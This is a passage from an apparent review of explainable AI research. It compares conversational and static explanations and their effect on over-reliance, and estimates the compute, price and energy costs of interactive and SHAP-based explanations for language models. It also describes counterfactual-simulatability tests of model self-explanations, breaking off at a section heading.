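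He and colleagues also measured understanding without relying on people's own opinions. Participants named the three facts that had influenced their decision most, and the researchers compared these with SHAP's ranking for the target model. The GPT-4 group's answers matched SHAP's ranking significantly less well than those of the dashboard and menu-chat groups. The measure is narrow because it treats SHAP's ranking as correct, and someone who had just looked at a SHAP chart could copy its top three facts. Still, the result provides no evidence that free conversation taught people more.

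The GPT-4 comparison is also weaker than the others, because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up after they had registered their hypotheses and planned the original sample. The difference in over-reliance is big enough to take seriously, but it needs a replication that assigns people to all the groups at the same time.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a chat with a dashboard for a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. It reports that the chat group followed the system's advice more often than the dashboard group but was no more accurate. The shares of decisions that matched the advice were 0.74 with no explanation, 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with the chat. He and colleagues' figures for loans are the same to two decimals. Unless someone explains the match, it is safer not to count this as an independent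 result.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works better than they do. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and He and colleagues suggest that it caused the over-reliance. For example, a case officer might ask the system why it recommends rejecting an applicant and what would change the result, and get a clear answer each time. The officer would feel that he had examined the system, but he would not have learned when it makes mistakes. On this account, better conversation makes the problem worse because fluent answers strengthen that feeling.

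The supporting evidence is correlational. Participants who reported better understanding, more useful explanations and more trust also tended to agree with the advice more, and to keep fewer correct decisions when the advice was wrong. The illusion would produce this pattern, but He and colleagues did not compare how well people thought they understood the model with how well they actually understood it.

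Other explanations fit about as well. Some people are more trusting than others, and this trait was related to higher reported understanding, higher trust and more agreement, so it could create the correlations without any illusion of understanding. The GPT-4 group also reported slightly less trust than the other explanation groups, although the difference was not significant. If fluent conversation had inflated their sense of understanding, one would expect them to report more trust.

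Tiredness may have mattered too. He and colleagues paid a basic £4, plus 5p for each correct decision, for a task they expected to take half an hour. The GPT-4 group spent over an hour on it. After a long exchange about the seventh applicant, accepting the advice is the easy way to finish. To test the illusion directly, researchers could ask people to rate their understanding, predict the model's decisions on new applications, and then rate their understanding again. A much lower second rating would be much better evidence of the illusion.

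Fixed explanations can also lead people to accept wrong recommendations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence rather than judging each one on its content. When the model was wrong, they performed best in the conditions that they liked and trusted least. Interviews about which kind of explanation people prefer may therefore be a poor guide to which kind helps them most when the model is wrong.

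### Interaction without conversation

An experiment on bird pictures suggests that even accurate answers can lead people to accept a wrong output. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, gave 18 machine learning experts a classifier's label for each bird and asked them to accept or reject it. Half of the labels were wrong. In the static version, participants saw which parts of the picture the classifier had matched to earlier examples. In the interactive version, they could also choose which squares of the picture the classifier should use, rerun it and see the new label. Each rerun answered a "what if" question about the classifier, although there was no chat.

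| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions overall | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| When the original label was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| When the original label was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference across 1,400 decisions was not statistically significant. The participants were experts and used the control about twice per picture on average, so lack of skill or interest probably doesn't explain this result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier already used the right regions in most pictures, because the birds were clearly visible and near the centre. They also point out that guiding a weak classifier often can't correct it.

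When rerunning the classifier changed a wrong label to the right one, people correctly rejected the original label 65.43% of the time. When the wrong label stayed the same, they rejected it only 52.55% of the time, barely better than chance. The pictures on which the classifier stayed wrong may have been harder. But it is also natural to take an answer more seriously when it stays the same after a challenge, and a classifier with a consistent fault will often repeat its wrong answer.

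The loan applicant could make the same mistake. If a model that uses only her postcode rejects her after she raises the income on the form, and again after she lowers the loan amount, she might wrongly conclude that her application had no chance on its merits.

### When a language model explains its own answer

None of these experiments asked people to question a language model about its own output. The nearest evidence is a neuroradiology study, described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, in which GPT-4 wrote out reasons for its recommendations. Readers took detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to the recommendations even when they were wrong. This fits the loan results, but the explanations were static, so the study can't show whether follow-up questions would have exposed the errors or made them more convincing.

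The loan results may not carry over to language models that explain their own answers. In He and colleagues' GPT-4 chat, the advice came from a separate loan model and the explanations started from the output of analysis tools. When a language model explains its own answer, the same error can produce both the answer and the reasons for it. Unlike the loan model, a language model may withdraw a wrong answer when a user points out the mistake, but it may also withdraw a right one because the user objected. An experiment would have to record whether the answer changed during the conversation as well as whether the user accepted it.

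The design used by He and colleagues would work here with small changes. Participants would answer a question alone, see the language model's answer, and then either read a fixed self-explanation or ask the model questions. The researchers would need to include many wrong model answers and report participants' decisions on right and wrong answers separately, since an average over both can hide over-reliance.

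### Separating conversation from the information it brings

A group that has a conversation usually gets more than a chance to ask questions. In the 2023 image experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups about the same amount of time, but the chat group also got an expert's knowledge. The readers saw the same page for 15 minutes, which was unlikely to make it much clearer what a deep learning model was if they didn't already know. The experts' replies may also have kept people's attention, while the readers were probably bored by a page they had already read.

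The questions people asked suggest that much of the benefit was general information. Zhang and colleagues collected 397 of them:

| Subject of the question | Number |
|---|---|
| Basic concepts of explanation methods | 95 |
| How the explanation methods work | 91 |
| Basic concepts in machine learning | 85 |
| Uses, performance and limits of the models | 68 |
| Other explanations, including "what if" questions | 42 |
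| How to read the diagram | 16 |

Almost half asked about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is. A page of common questions and answers could cover most of these without a conversation.

Some questions would have been harder to predict. At least four participants thought that a Grad-CAM heatmap measured the temperature of the objects in the picture. One wondered how this was possible, since the animal in a photograph doesn't give off heat. Few designers would think to address this misunderstanding on a help page, yet anyone who has it will misread the whole explanation. Conversation has an advantage here because the expert only finds out about the confusion when the person asks.

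In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for conversation over written questions and answers. They used a model that predicts hourly bike rentals and deliberately trained it on too little data, so that it made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong wind. All 42 participants saw the same charts of how each feature affected the prediction. One group could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the other could read fixed questions and answers on the topics the assistant was designed to cover. After a practice phase, everyone made predictions without help and answered questions about the model.

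Participants' predictions were off by 99 bikes on average, compared with 121 for the model, so people learned to correct some of its mistakes. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about the model's behaviour (guessing would give 20%) and 33% of the questions about where it went wrong (guessing would give 17%). Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the groups on any of the three measures.

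This pilot had too few participants to detect anything but a large difference. Participants also made only modest use of either kind of help, which limited how much they could learn from the assistant. The result is a reason to doubt that conversation has a large advantage over good written answers, but it doesn't rule out a small or moderate one.

Another approach is to offer the same explanations through both interfaces. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat and a dashboard that explained a heart disease classifier using the same SHAP scores, counterfactuals and "what if" tool. Participants found the chat easier to start with, but liked that the dashboard showed information about the whole model and about one patient together. All three interviewees recommended combining the two. The experiment had only five participants,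 too few to show whether either interface led to more accurate answers.

The EMCEE experiment partly controls for attention, although Zhang and colleagues did not present it that way. People who talked to the original LLaVA-1.5 also had their questions answered in a chat, but the answers were less accurate and sometimes harder to understand. They improved by 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the EMCEE group. If attention alone explained the benefit, the two groups should have improved by about the same amount. The difference suggests that what the explainer writes matters more than having a chat, although the groups were small.

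#### The transcript control

A better design would give a second person the transcript of someone else's conversation. This is a form of *yoked control*, in which each person in one group receives exactly what a partner in another group received. In the simplest version, participants are split at random into four groups:

| Group | Gets the information from the conversation | Chooses the questions |
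|---|---|---|
| Has a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a partner's transcript | Yes | No |
| Reads answers to common questions | Some of it | No |
| Rereads the static explanation | No | No |

If people who read transcripts do much better than people who reread the static explanation, the extra information is valuable. If people who have conversations do better still, choosing the questions also helps. If conversations are no better than transcripts, a developer could save money by publishing a few good transcripts. The results from the group with common questions would show whether even the transcripts are necessary. To keep the time equal, the transcript should appear one message at a time, at the pace of the original conversation.

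Any remaining advantage for conversation could arise because the answers fit the questioner's own gaps in knowledge, or because thinking of a question helps people learn. Someone who never thought that a heatmap measures temperature gains little from reading three messages correcting that mistake. Researchers could separate these causes by pairing people who made the same mistakes on a first test, so that the transcript addresses the reader's confusion as well as the questioner's. If the advantage disappeared, it came mostly from the fit, and if it remained, asking probably helped.

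The final task should include cases where the target model is wrong. Otherwise, a group that had only become more willing to agree with the model could appear to understand it better.

Such an experiment would need more people than most of those described here. In the 2023 study, conversation improved choices with LIME by 0.12 more than rereading did, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18. If half of that gain, 0.06, came from people choosing their own questions, researchers would need about 145 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, though using the scores from the first test could reduce that number. Zhang and colleagues had conversations with 30 people about LIME. At 15 minutes each, 145 conversations would take human experts about 36 hours, while a language model could hold many of them at once.

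## What interactive explanations cost to compute

At the prices two large providers listed in late 2026, a fourteen-question conversation about a loan decision costs about six cents, roughly nine times as much as a single written explanation. If the model that made the decision is a language model, a feature-attribution chart for the same decision can easily cost a hundred times as much as the conversation.

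### How the number of tokens grows

Take a language model that explains its own decision on a loan application. Let C be the number of tokens in the starting context (the instructions, the application and the decision), u the length of each question, a the length of each answer, and T the number of exchanges. To answer question k, the model reads the starting context, all k − 1 earlier exchanges and the new question, and then writes its answer. It therefore processes C + k(u + a) tokens for that exchange. Over the whole conversation, the total is

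TC + T(u + a) + (u + a)T(T − 1)/2

The first term comes from reading the starting context T times, the second from processing each question and answer once, and the third from rereading earlier exchanges. The third term grows with the square of T, so the compute needed rises quickly as conversations get longer.

With prompt caching, the total falls to

C + T(u + a)

Suppose the starting context takes 2,000 tokens, each question 20 and each answer 300. The first row below is a static explanation, equivalent to a conversation that stops after one answer. People asked EMCEE roughly nine questions in the image experiment.

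| Exchanges | Tokens without caching | Tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,320 | 2,320 |
| 9 | 32,400 | 4,880 |
| 14 | 61,600 | 6,480 |
| 28 | 185,920 | 10,960 |

At fourteen exchanges, the uncached conversation takes almost 27 times as many tokens as the static explanation, and the cached one takes almost three times as many. This is also when the number of tokens spent rereading the earlier conversation (29,120) first exceeds the number spent rereading the application and instructions (28,000).

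The formula for caching slightly underestimates the total. According to *Prompt caching*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, the cache covers what the model read for a request but not the answer it wrote. The model has to process each answer again, as new input, when the next question arrives. In the fourteen-question case, the model reprocesses thirteen answers, which brings the total to 10,380 tokens.

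### What caching leaves behind

OpenAI says its cache holds intermediate results called keys and values, which the model uses to refer back to earlier tokens as it processes new ones. The provider has to store these numbers, which take up far more space than the text. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and 80 layers might store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in every layer. That is about 330 kilobytes per token and 2.1 gigabytes for the full conversation. A million such conversations would fill about 2,100 terabytes.

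This probably explains why providers delete the stored results so soon. By default, Anthropic keeps them for five minutes from the start of the last request that used them, and OpenAI's current models keep them for at least thirty minutes. OpenAI also stores them on individual machines, so a question can reuse them only if it reaches a machine that holds a matching copy.

Even with caching, the model must compare each new token with every stored token before it, a step called attention. Ideal caching reduces the number of comparisons for the fourteen exchanges from about 147 million to 21 million per attention unit, compared with 2.7 million for the static explanation. The number still grows with the square of the conversation's length.

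The model can also reuse stored results only while the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. This is true of an ordinary conversation, because each exchange is added to the end. But if a developer puts the current time at the top of the instructions, every request begins differently and the model has to process the whole text again.

### The price of one conversation and of a million

Companies charge different rates for reading, writing and reusing tokens, so a token count alone doesn't determine the bill. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company's mid-priced model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Storing text in the cache cost $2.50 per million tokens, and reusing it cost $0.10 per million. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same four rates for GPT-6.2 Sol in late November, so the bill below applies to both models.

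| | Static explanation | 14 exchanges, no caching | 14 exchanges, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 2,020 tokens, $0.004 | 57,400 tokens, $0.115 | none |
| Storing in the cache | none | none | 6,180 tokens, $0.015 |
| Reusing from the cache | none | none | 51,220 tokens, $0.005 |
| Writing | 300 tokens, $0.003 | 4,200 tokens, $0.042 | 4,200 tokens, $0.042 |
| Total | $0.007 | $0.157 | $0.063 |

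Caching cuts the token count by 83% to 89%, depending on whether the model processes its answers twice, but it cuts the bill by only 60%. Two-thirds of the remaining bill is for writing the answers, so a developer who wants to save more money should consider shortening the answers before trimming the instructions.

Conversations with slow readers cost more. If the applicant always took over five minutes to ask her next question, Anthropic's default cache would expire every time, and the developer would pay the higher storage rate for the entire text at every exchange. The conversation would then cost 18.6 cents, more than it would without caching. Anthropic will keep the results for an hour if the developer pays $4 per million stored tokens. This raises the price of the ordinary conversation from 6.3 to 7.2 cents, which seems worthwhile for explanations that people need time to think about.

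For a million users with one conversation each, the cached version costs about $63,000, compared with $157,000 without caching and $7,000 for static explanations. If each user had one conversation a day, the cached version would cost nearly $23 million a year. A real service would probably pay much less, because most people ask fewer than fourteen questions before accepting or rejecting a decision.

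The choice of model affects the cost more than caching does. The same million conversations would cost about $3,400 with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, and about $240,000 with Claude Fable 5.2, which is meant for demanding work. But a developer can choose the model only when a separate explainer is used, because self-explanations have to come from the target model, whatever its price.

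Static explanations can also be generated at a discount, because nobody needs to wait for them. Anthropic charges half price for work it can finish later, and OpenAI takes 30% to 40% off background requests with a completion window of two or eight hours. At half price, the static explanation costs about 0.35 cents, and the conversation costs eighteen times as much.

### Hidden reasoning

These figures assume that the model writes only what the user sees. Many current models first write hidden reasoning, and providers charge for it at the full output rate. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden tokens per response. In its sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden, so the customer pays for about seven times as much text as the user can read.

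Hidden reasoning can easily add more to the cost of a conversation than caching saves. If each of the fourteen answers needed 1,000 hidden tokens, the conversation would cost 20 cents instead of 6. With 3,000 per answer, it would cost 48 cents.

Hidden reasoning can also make later questions more expensive if the model keeps it. In OpenAI's illustration of a conversation, the model discards its reasoning after each exchange. Recent Claude models keep theirs by default, and Anthropic counts it as input whenever the model reuses it. In the case with 1,000 hidden tokens per answer, keeping the reasoning raises the price from 20 to 24 cents. The extra 4 cents might be worth paying for an explanation, since the model would at least have its earlier reasoning when the applicant asks about it.

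Developers can usually set how much a model reasons. Looking up which feature ranked highest needs very little reasoning. Explaining why two similar applicants got different decisions may need much more, although extra reasoning doesn't guarantee a faithful answer.

### Operations and energy

Prices include profit and promotional discounts, so it also helps to look at the computation itself. For each token, a language model multiplies most of its parameters by an input number and adds each result to a running sum, so a rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the rule counts only the active ones.

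The imagined model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, therefore needs 140 billion operations per token. The static explanation takes about 0.3 quadrillion operations, and the conversation takes about 0.9 quadrillion with ideal caching and 8.6 quadrillion without caching. The rule leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text. If each of the model's 80 layers is 8,192 numbers wide, attention adds about 17 billion operations, or 12%, for the last token of the conversation.

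Energy use depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider keeps it, so measurements from working systems are more useful than operation counts. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) compares this with less than nine seconds of watching television. If each exchange in the loan conversation uses as much energy as the median prompt, fourteen exchanges use about 3.4 watt-hours, or about two minutes of television.

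Other estimates are similar. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The middle half of their estimates fell between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, compiled 134 published estimates and found that five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems agreed within a factor of 1.8.

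However, a median is a poor basis for planning a whole service. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses the companies' figures only as a rough comparison, because outsiders don't know exactly what kinds of requests the figures cover or how the companies served them. At Oviedo and colleagues' median, a billion queries would take 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but they put the daily demand for a billion queries at 0.7 gigawatt-hours, presumably because a minority of heavy queries raises the average. They also estimate that a query fifteen times longer than usual takes 3.91 watt-hours. One answer with heavy hidden reasoning could therefore use more energy than the entire fourteen-question conversation without it.

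Bahi calculates that if a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, their average draw is E/24 gigawatts. One loan-style conversation per person per day would draw about 0.14 gigawatts for a billion people, or 140 kilowatts for a million.

### Explanations that rerun the target model

A self-explanation takes one pass through the conversation for each answer. Feature attribution runs the target model many times, which can take far more computing power than having the model explain its decision in conversation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, warn that methods such as SHAP may take too much computing power to be practical for end users when the model has billions of parameters.

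Calculating exact SHAP values requires running the target model on every possible subset of the inputs. If a developer divides the loan application into 20 segments, there are 2²⁰ subsets, or 1,048,576. Suppose neutral filler replaces the missing segments, so that each run still uses 2,000 input tokens and outputs a one-token decision. The exact calculation for one applicant's chart then uses 2.1 billion input tokens and costs about $4,200 at Sonnet 5.5's list price.

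In practice, people average each segment's effect on the chance of approval over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. If a segment's effect varies across orders with standard deviation σ, the typical error after m orders is σ/√m. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, averaging over 100 orders reduces the typical error to 2 points. Each order needs 19 new runs, because all orders share the runs on the empty and the complete application.

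| Method | Runs of the target model | Typical sampling error | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one segment at a time | 21 | none, but it measures something simpler | $0.08 |
| SHAP, 100 random orders | 1,902 | 2 points | $7.63 |
| SHAP, 400 random orders | 7,602 | 1 point | $30.48 |
| Exact SHAP | 1,048,576 | none | $4,205 |

Removing one segment at a time takes little compute, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it ignores the connections between features. If income and postcode are each enough to cause a rejection, removing either one changes nothing, so both will look irrelevant.

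More runs reduce only the sampling error. An application with half its segments missing is unlike the target model's usual input. Zhao and colleagues describe models whose predictions stayed confident even when the remaining words made no sense. Even a very precise average over such texts may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats complete applications.

Caching can help with the exact calculation because many of the altered applications begin in the same way. If the developer runs them in a suitable order and reuses every shared beginning, the model has to process about 210 million tokens instead of 2.1 billion, but that is still impractical.

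All of this applies when the model being explained is a language model. The loan classifier in He and colleagues' experiment used eleven facts about each applicant, which gives only 2,048 possible sets of facts, and a small classifier can run on thousands of rows very quickly. In a system like TalkToModel, the language model that parses the questions may well take more compute to run than the classifier it helps explain.

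Answering a specific question can also be much cheaper than producing a chart. If the applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision, the target model needs to run once more on the altered application, which costs about 0.4 cents at the same price. A static attribution chart costs more because it covers all 20 segments, including many she would never have asked about. For explanations based on reruns, a conversation can therefore save money by finding out what the user wants to know.

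### Cheaper stand-in models

A developer could also save money by making most of the runs on a small language model instead of the target. Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth of what Sonnet 5.5 does, so 1,902 runs would cost 38 cents instead of $7.63. LIME also approximates the target, with a simple weighted sum, but it must run the target many times to fit that sum.

The chart would then describe Haiku's decisions, and it would be unfaithful to the target if the two models reach the same decision for different reasons. This can happen even when the models nearly always agree. For example, the target might use postcode while Haiku uses income, which is closely related to postcode. To find the problem, the developer has to compare the models on altered applications where income and postcode vary separately.

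The developer can also use the target to correct the stand-in. Each segment's estimated effect is its average effect on the stand-in over many orders, plus the average difference between its effects on the target and the stand-in over a few orders. Adding this difference removes the stand-in's bias, and estimating it takes few runs if the two models behave alike.

To continue the example, suppose the difference between the two models' effects has a standard deviation of 5 points, while the effects themselves have a standard deviation of 20. With 400 orders on Haiku and 10 more on both models, the typical error is 1.9 points. This costs about $2.30, less than a third of the cost of similar accuracy using the target alone. If the differences varied as much as the effects, the target would need about as many runs as before, and the money spent on the stand-in would be wasted. The saving therefore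 depends on how much the differences vary, which the developer doesn't know until both models have run on the same altered texts. A small trial can give a first estimate before the developer pays for the rest.

### Explaining on demand or in advance

A company can prepare explanations before anyone asks for them. A team at OpenAI tried this in 2023, using GPT-4 to write a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons, or small internal units, in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A label might be "responds to place names." The team scored each label by having a language model use it to predict how active the neuron would be on various texts, then comparing the predictions with the real activity.

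Predicting activity word by word takes many tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a cheaper open-source pipeline in 2024. Among other changes, it could score a label by asking a model which passages fit the label, instead of having it predict activity for each word.

Writing the labels has become cheap. If each label requires reading 2,000 tokens of examples and writing 100, labelling 307,200 neurons would cost about $770 with Sonnet 5.5 and $38 with Haiku 5.5 at Anthropic's half-price rate for work without a deadline. Labelling ten million internal features, a more realistic number for a large model, would cost about $25,000 with Sonnet and $1,250 with Haiku. Scoring the labels would cost extra, and Haiku might write worse labels.

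Labelling everything in advance at half price saves money only if users eventually ask for more than half of the possible labels. Suppose p is the ordinary price of a label, N is the number of possible labels and D is the number of different labels users eventually request. Advance labelling then costs pN/2, while writing labels only on request and keeping them for later users costs pD. With OpenAI's smaller discounts for background work, users would have to request 60% to 70% of the labels for advance labelling to be cheaper.

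Someone who looks at a few hundred neurons will never get close to that. But some questions, such as "which neurons respond to postcodes?", require a search of all the labels, which conversations about individual neurons can't replace. Labelling neurons in advance makes sense for search and when many users study the same model over a long period.

New model versions shorten the time that labels stay useful. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol in late September 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol by late November. A new version can change what the neurons respond to, so anyone who wants reliable labels has to relabel the neurons or at least check the old labels. Newer explainers that answer questions about a model's activations don't need everything labelled first, though training them also takes compute.

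The same choice comes up with ordinary questions from users. A lender could have Sonnet 5.5 answer ten common questions for each rejected applicant overnight, using one request per applicant. Reading the context once and writing ten 300-token answers would cost 1.7 cents per applicant at the discounted rate. This is cheaper than holding conversations on demand if the prepared answers cover what applicants want to know and more than about 27% of applicants would otherwise ask fourteen questions.

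Preparing answers in advance makes even more sense for questions about basic concepts, because the answers are the same for every applicant. The lender can pay to generate them once, have a person correct them, and use the conversation only for the remaining questions.

### Waiting time

Response time, as well as money, limits interaction. In the interviews by Lakkaraju and colleagues, 21 of the 26 practitioners wanted answers in real time. A user who has to wait a minute for each reply will probably ask fewer questions, and so get less from a system whose main advantage is that she can ask them.

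The user waits while the model reads the conversation and does any hidden reasoning, and then while it writes the visible answer. Caching shortens the reading. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, from the time of Claude 3.5, reports that caching cut the wait for the first token in a ten-turn conversation with long instructions from about 10 seconds to about 2.5. It also cut the cost by 53%, close to the 60% calculated above. Current models will have different times, but the reason for the saving is the same. OpenAI also lets developers process shared instructions before the user types anything, so the first answer can start sooner.

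Caching does not make the model write faster. If a model writes 60 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 5 seconds, and the user can start reading immediately. If the model first writes 3,000 hidden tokens, the user waits 50 seconds before the answer begins. Over fourteen questions, these waits add up to nearly 12 minutes.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge more for faster output. For some of its models, Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at twice the price. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. Developers can also reduce the wait by lowering the amount of reasoning, or make it feel shorter by having the model write a brief opening remark before it reasons, though the answer won't arrive any sooner.

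The problem is worse for attribution on a language model. If one chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the imagined 70-billion-parameter model would need 0.7 seconds to read each altered application. The 1,902 runs for a sampled chart would take 22 minutes, and the exact calculation would take eight and a half days. The runs don't depend on one another, so a hundred chips could finish the sampled chart in about 13 seconds. But the developer would have to keep those chips free for whenever a user asked, which is hard to justify for occasional questions.

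The user's time may cost more than the computing. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people with the GPT-4 chat spent 40 minutes longer on ten applicants than people who got no explanation. At the task's basic pay of £8 an hour, the extra time was worth about £5.30. Ten fourteen-question conversations would cost 63 cents at current prices, about a tenth as much. For a bank that pays its loan officers considerably more than £8 an hour, computing would be a minor part of the expense, and the lack of any clear gain in accuracy would be a much better reason to hesitate.

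### Falling prices

In 2024, Singh and colleagues listed immense computational cost among the main challenges for explanations from language models. Prices have fallen a lot since then. At listed rates, the fourteen-question conversation would cost 51 cents with Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, and 12.5 cents with Opus 5.5. According to *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens in the summer of 2026. By late September, its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost 50 cents per million.

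Google told Axios that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Oviedo and colleagues think improvements to models, software and hardware could reduce energy use a further 8- to 20-fold.

This largely resolves the concern about ordinary conversations, at least for a lender that can afford a few cents per applicant. The concern is harder to dismiss if explanations use more tokens as prices fall. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if 10% of a billion daily queries became long ones, energy demand would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and efficiency improvements would reduce it only to 0.8. An explainer that reasons at length before every reply could similarly offset the savings from lower prices.

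Lower prices barely help with exact SHAP values, because each additional segment doubles the number of runs. A tenfold price cut pays for about three more segments, so computing the values for an applicant's form with 23 segments would cost about as much as a form with 20 did before the cut.

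## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

An explanation of one decision usually implies something about other decisions. If a language model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income was too low, a much higher income should change the answer, but a new postcode should not. *Counterfactual simulatability* is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict the target model's answers to changed inputs. The target models in the experiments below are all language models, and they wrote most of the explanations themselves.

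These self-explanations generally help other language models predict the target model's behaviour, but they helped people very little in the one recent experiment that included human participants. An explanation written by a different model helps nearly as much as the target model's own, so these results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they first appear.

### How the test works

The procedure has five steps:

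1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Researchers write or collect related questions, such as the same loan application with a higher income.
3. A predictor (a person or another language model) sees the original question and answer, and guesses how the target model will answer each related question.
4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation.
5. The target model answers the related questions, and the researchers count the correct guesses.

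If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the *simulatability gain* is

gain = A₁ − A₀

A predictor who is nearly always right already has little room to improve, so the normalised version divides the gain by the room that was left:

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 related questions right without the explanation and 79 with it. The gain is 0.09. There were 30 wrong guesses to correct, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A predictor who went from 90 to 93 would have a gain of only 0.03 but the same normalised gain. A negative result means the predictor did better without the explanation.

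Both measures are net figures. Nine more correct guesses could mean that the explanation corrected nine wrong guesses and spoiled no right ones, or corrected twenty and spoiled eleven.

Sarkar's objection to self-explanations doesn't affect this test, which scores only the predictions.

### The first results for language models

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply the test to explanations that language models write freely. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it is not.

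"Do Models Explain Themselves?" tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 let people predict the models' answers to related questions. The tasks were answering yes/no questions that require several facts and judging which of two replies people would prefer. Language models wrote the related questions, and human annotators decided what answer the explanation implied for each one, skipping those for which it implied nothing. On the yes/no questions, the models' real answers matched the implied ones about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reasoning written before the answer did not do substantially better than a justification written afterwards. The match rate also had no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make those explanations any better for predicting its behaviour.

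Chen and colleagues checked that their measure could detect a bad explanation by making the model justify the answer it had not chosen. The match rate fell from 83% to 38%.

However, the 80% has no baseline because the annotators never guessed without the explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed. In later experiments on other kinds of question, predictors were right between 64% and 75% of the time with no explanation.

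### How much explanations help with newer models

Those later figures come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets were tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might resign, incomes in the US census, and a bank's marketing campaign. They turned each row into a short description of a person and asked the models for a yes/no prediction. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars.

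For the tabular data, each related question described another person in the same dataset who differed in at most two items, so the experiment closely matches the loan example. It used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, with five smaller or cheaper language models as predictors. The table shows the predictors' average results for seven of the target models.

| Target model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
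|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped predict the model's behaviour. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 0.11 to 0.37. Very small models wrote the least useful explanations, but usefulness showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Letting the model reason for longer made little difference.

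The subject mattered more, with an average normalised gain across the target models of 0.43 for diabetes and only 0.06 for the car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B's explanations of the dilemmas it was −0.30, so predictors would have done better without them. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on questions designed to reveal social bias. The normalised gains were 0.09 and 0.03, which is worrying for anyone who wants to question a model about discrimination.

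The models also rated their confidence as high, medium or low. High-confidence explanations had a gain of 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 for low-confidence ones, although high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% against 68%). A model's stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to its explanation than to its answer. The pattern was inconsistent in the smaller open models, and few answers came with low confidence.

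#### Explanations that mislead every predictor

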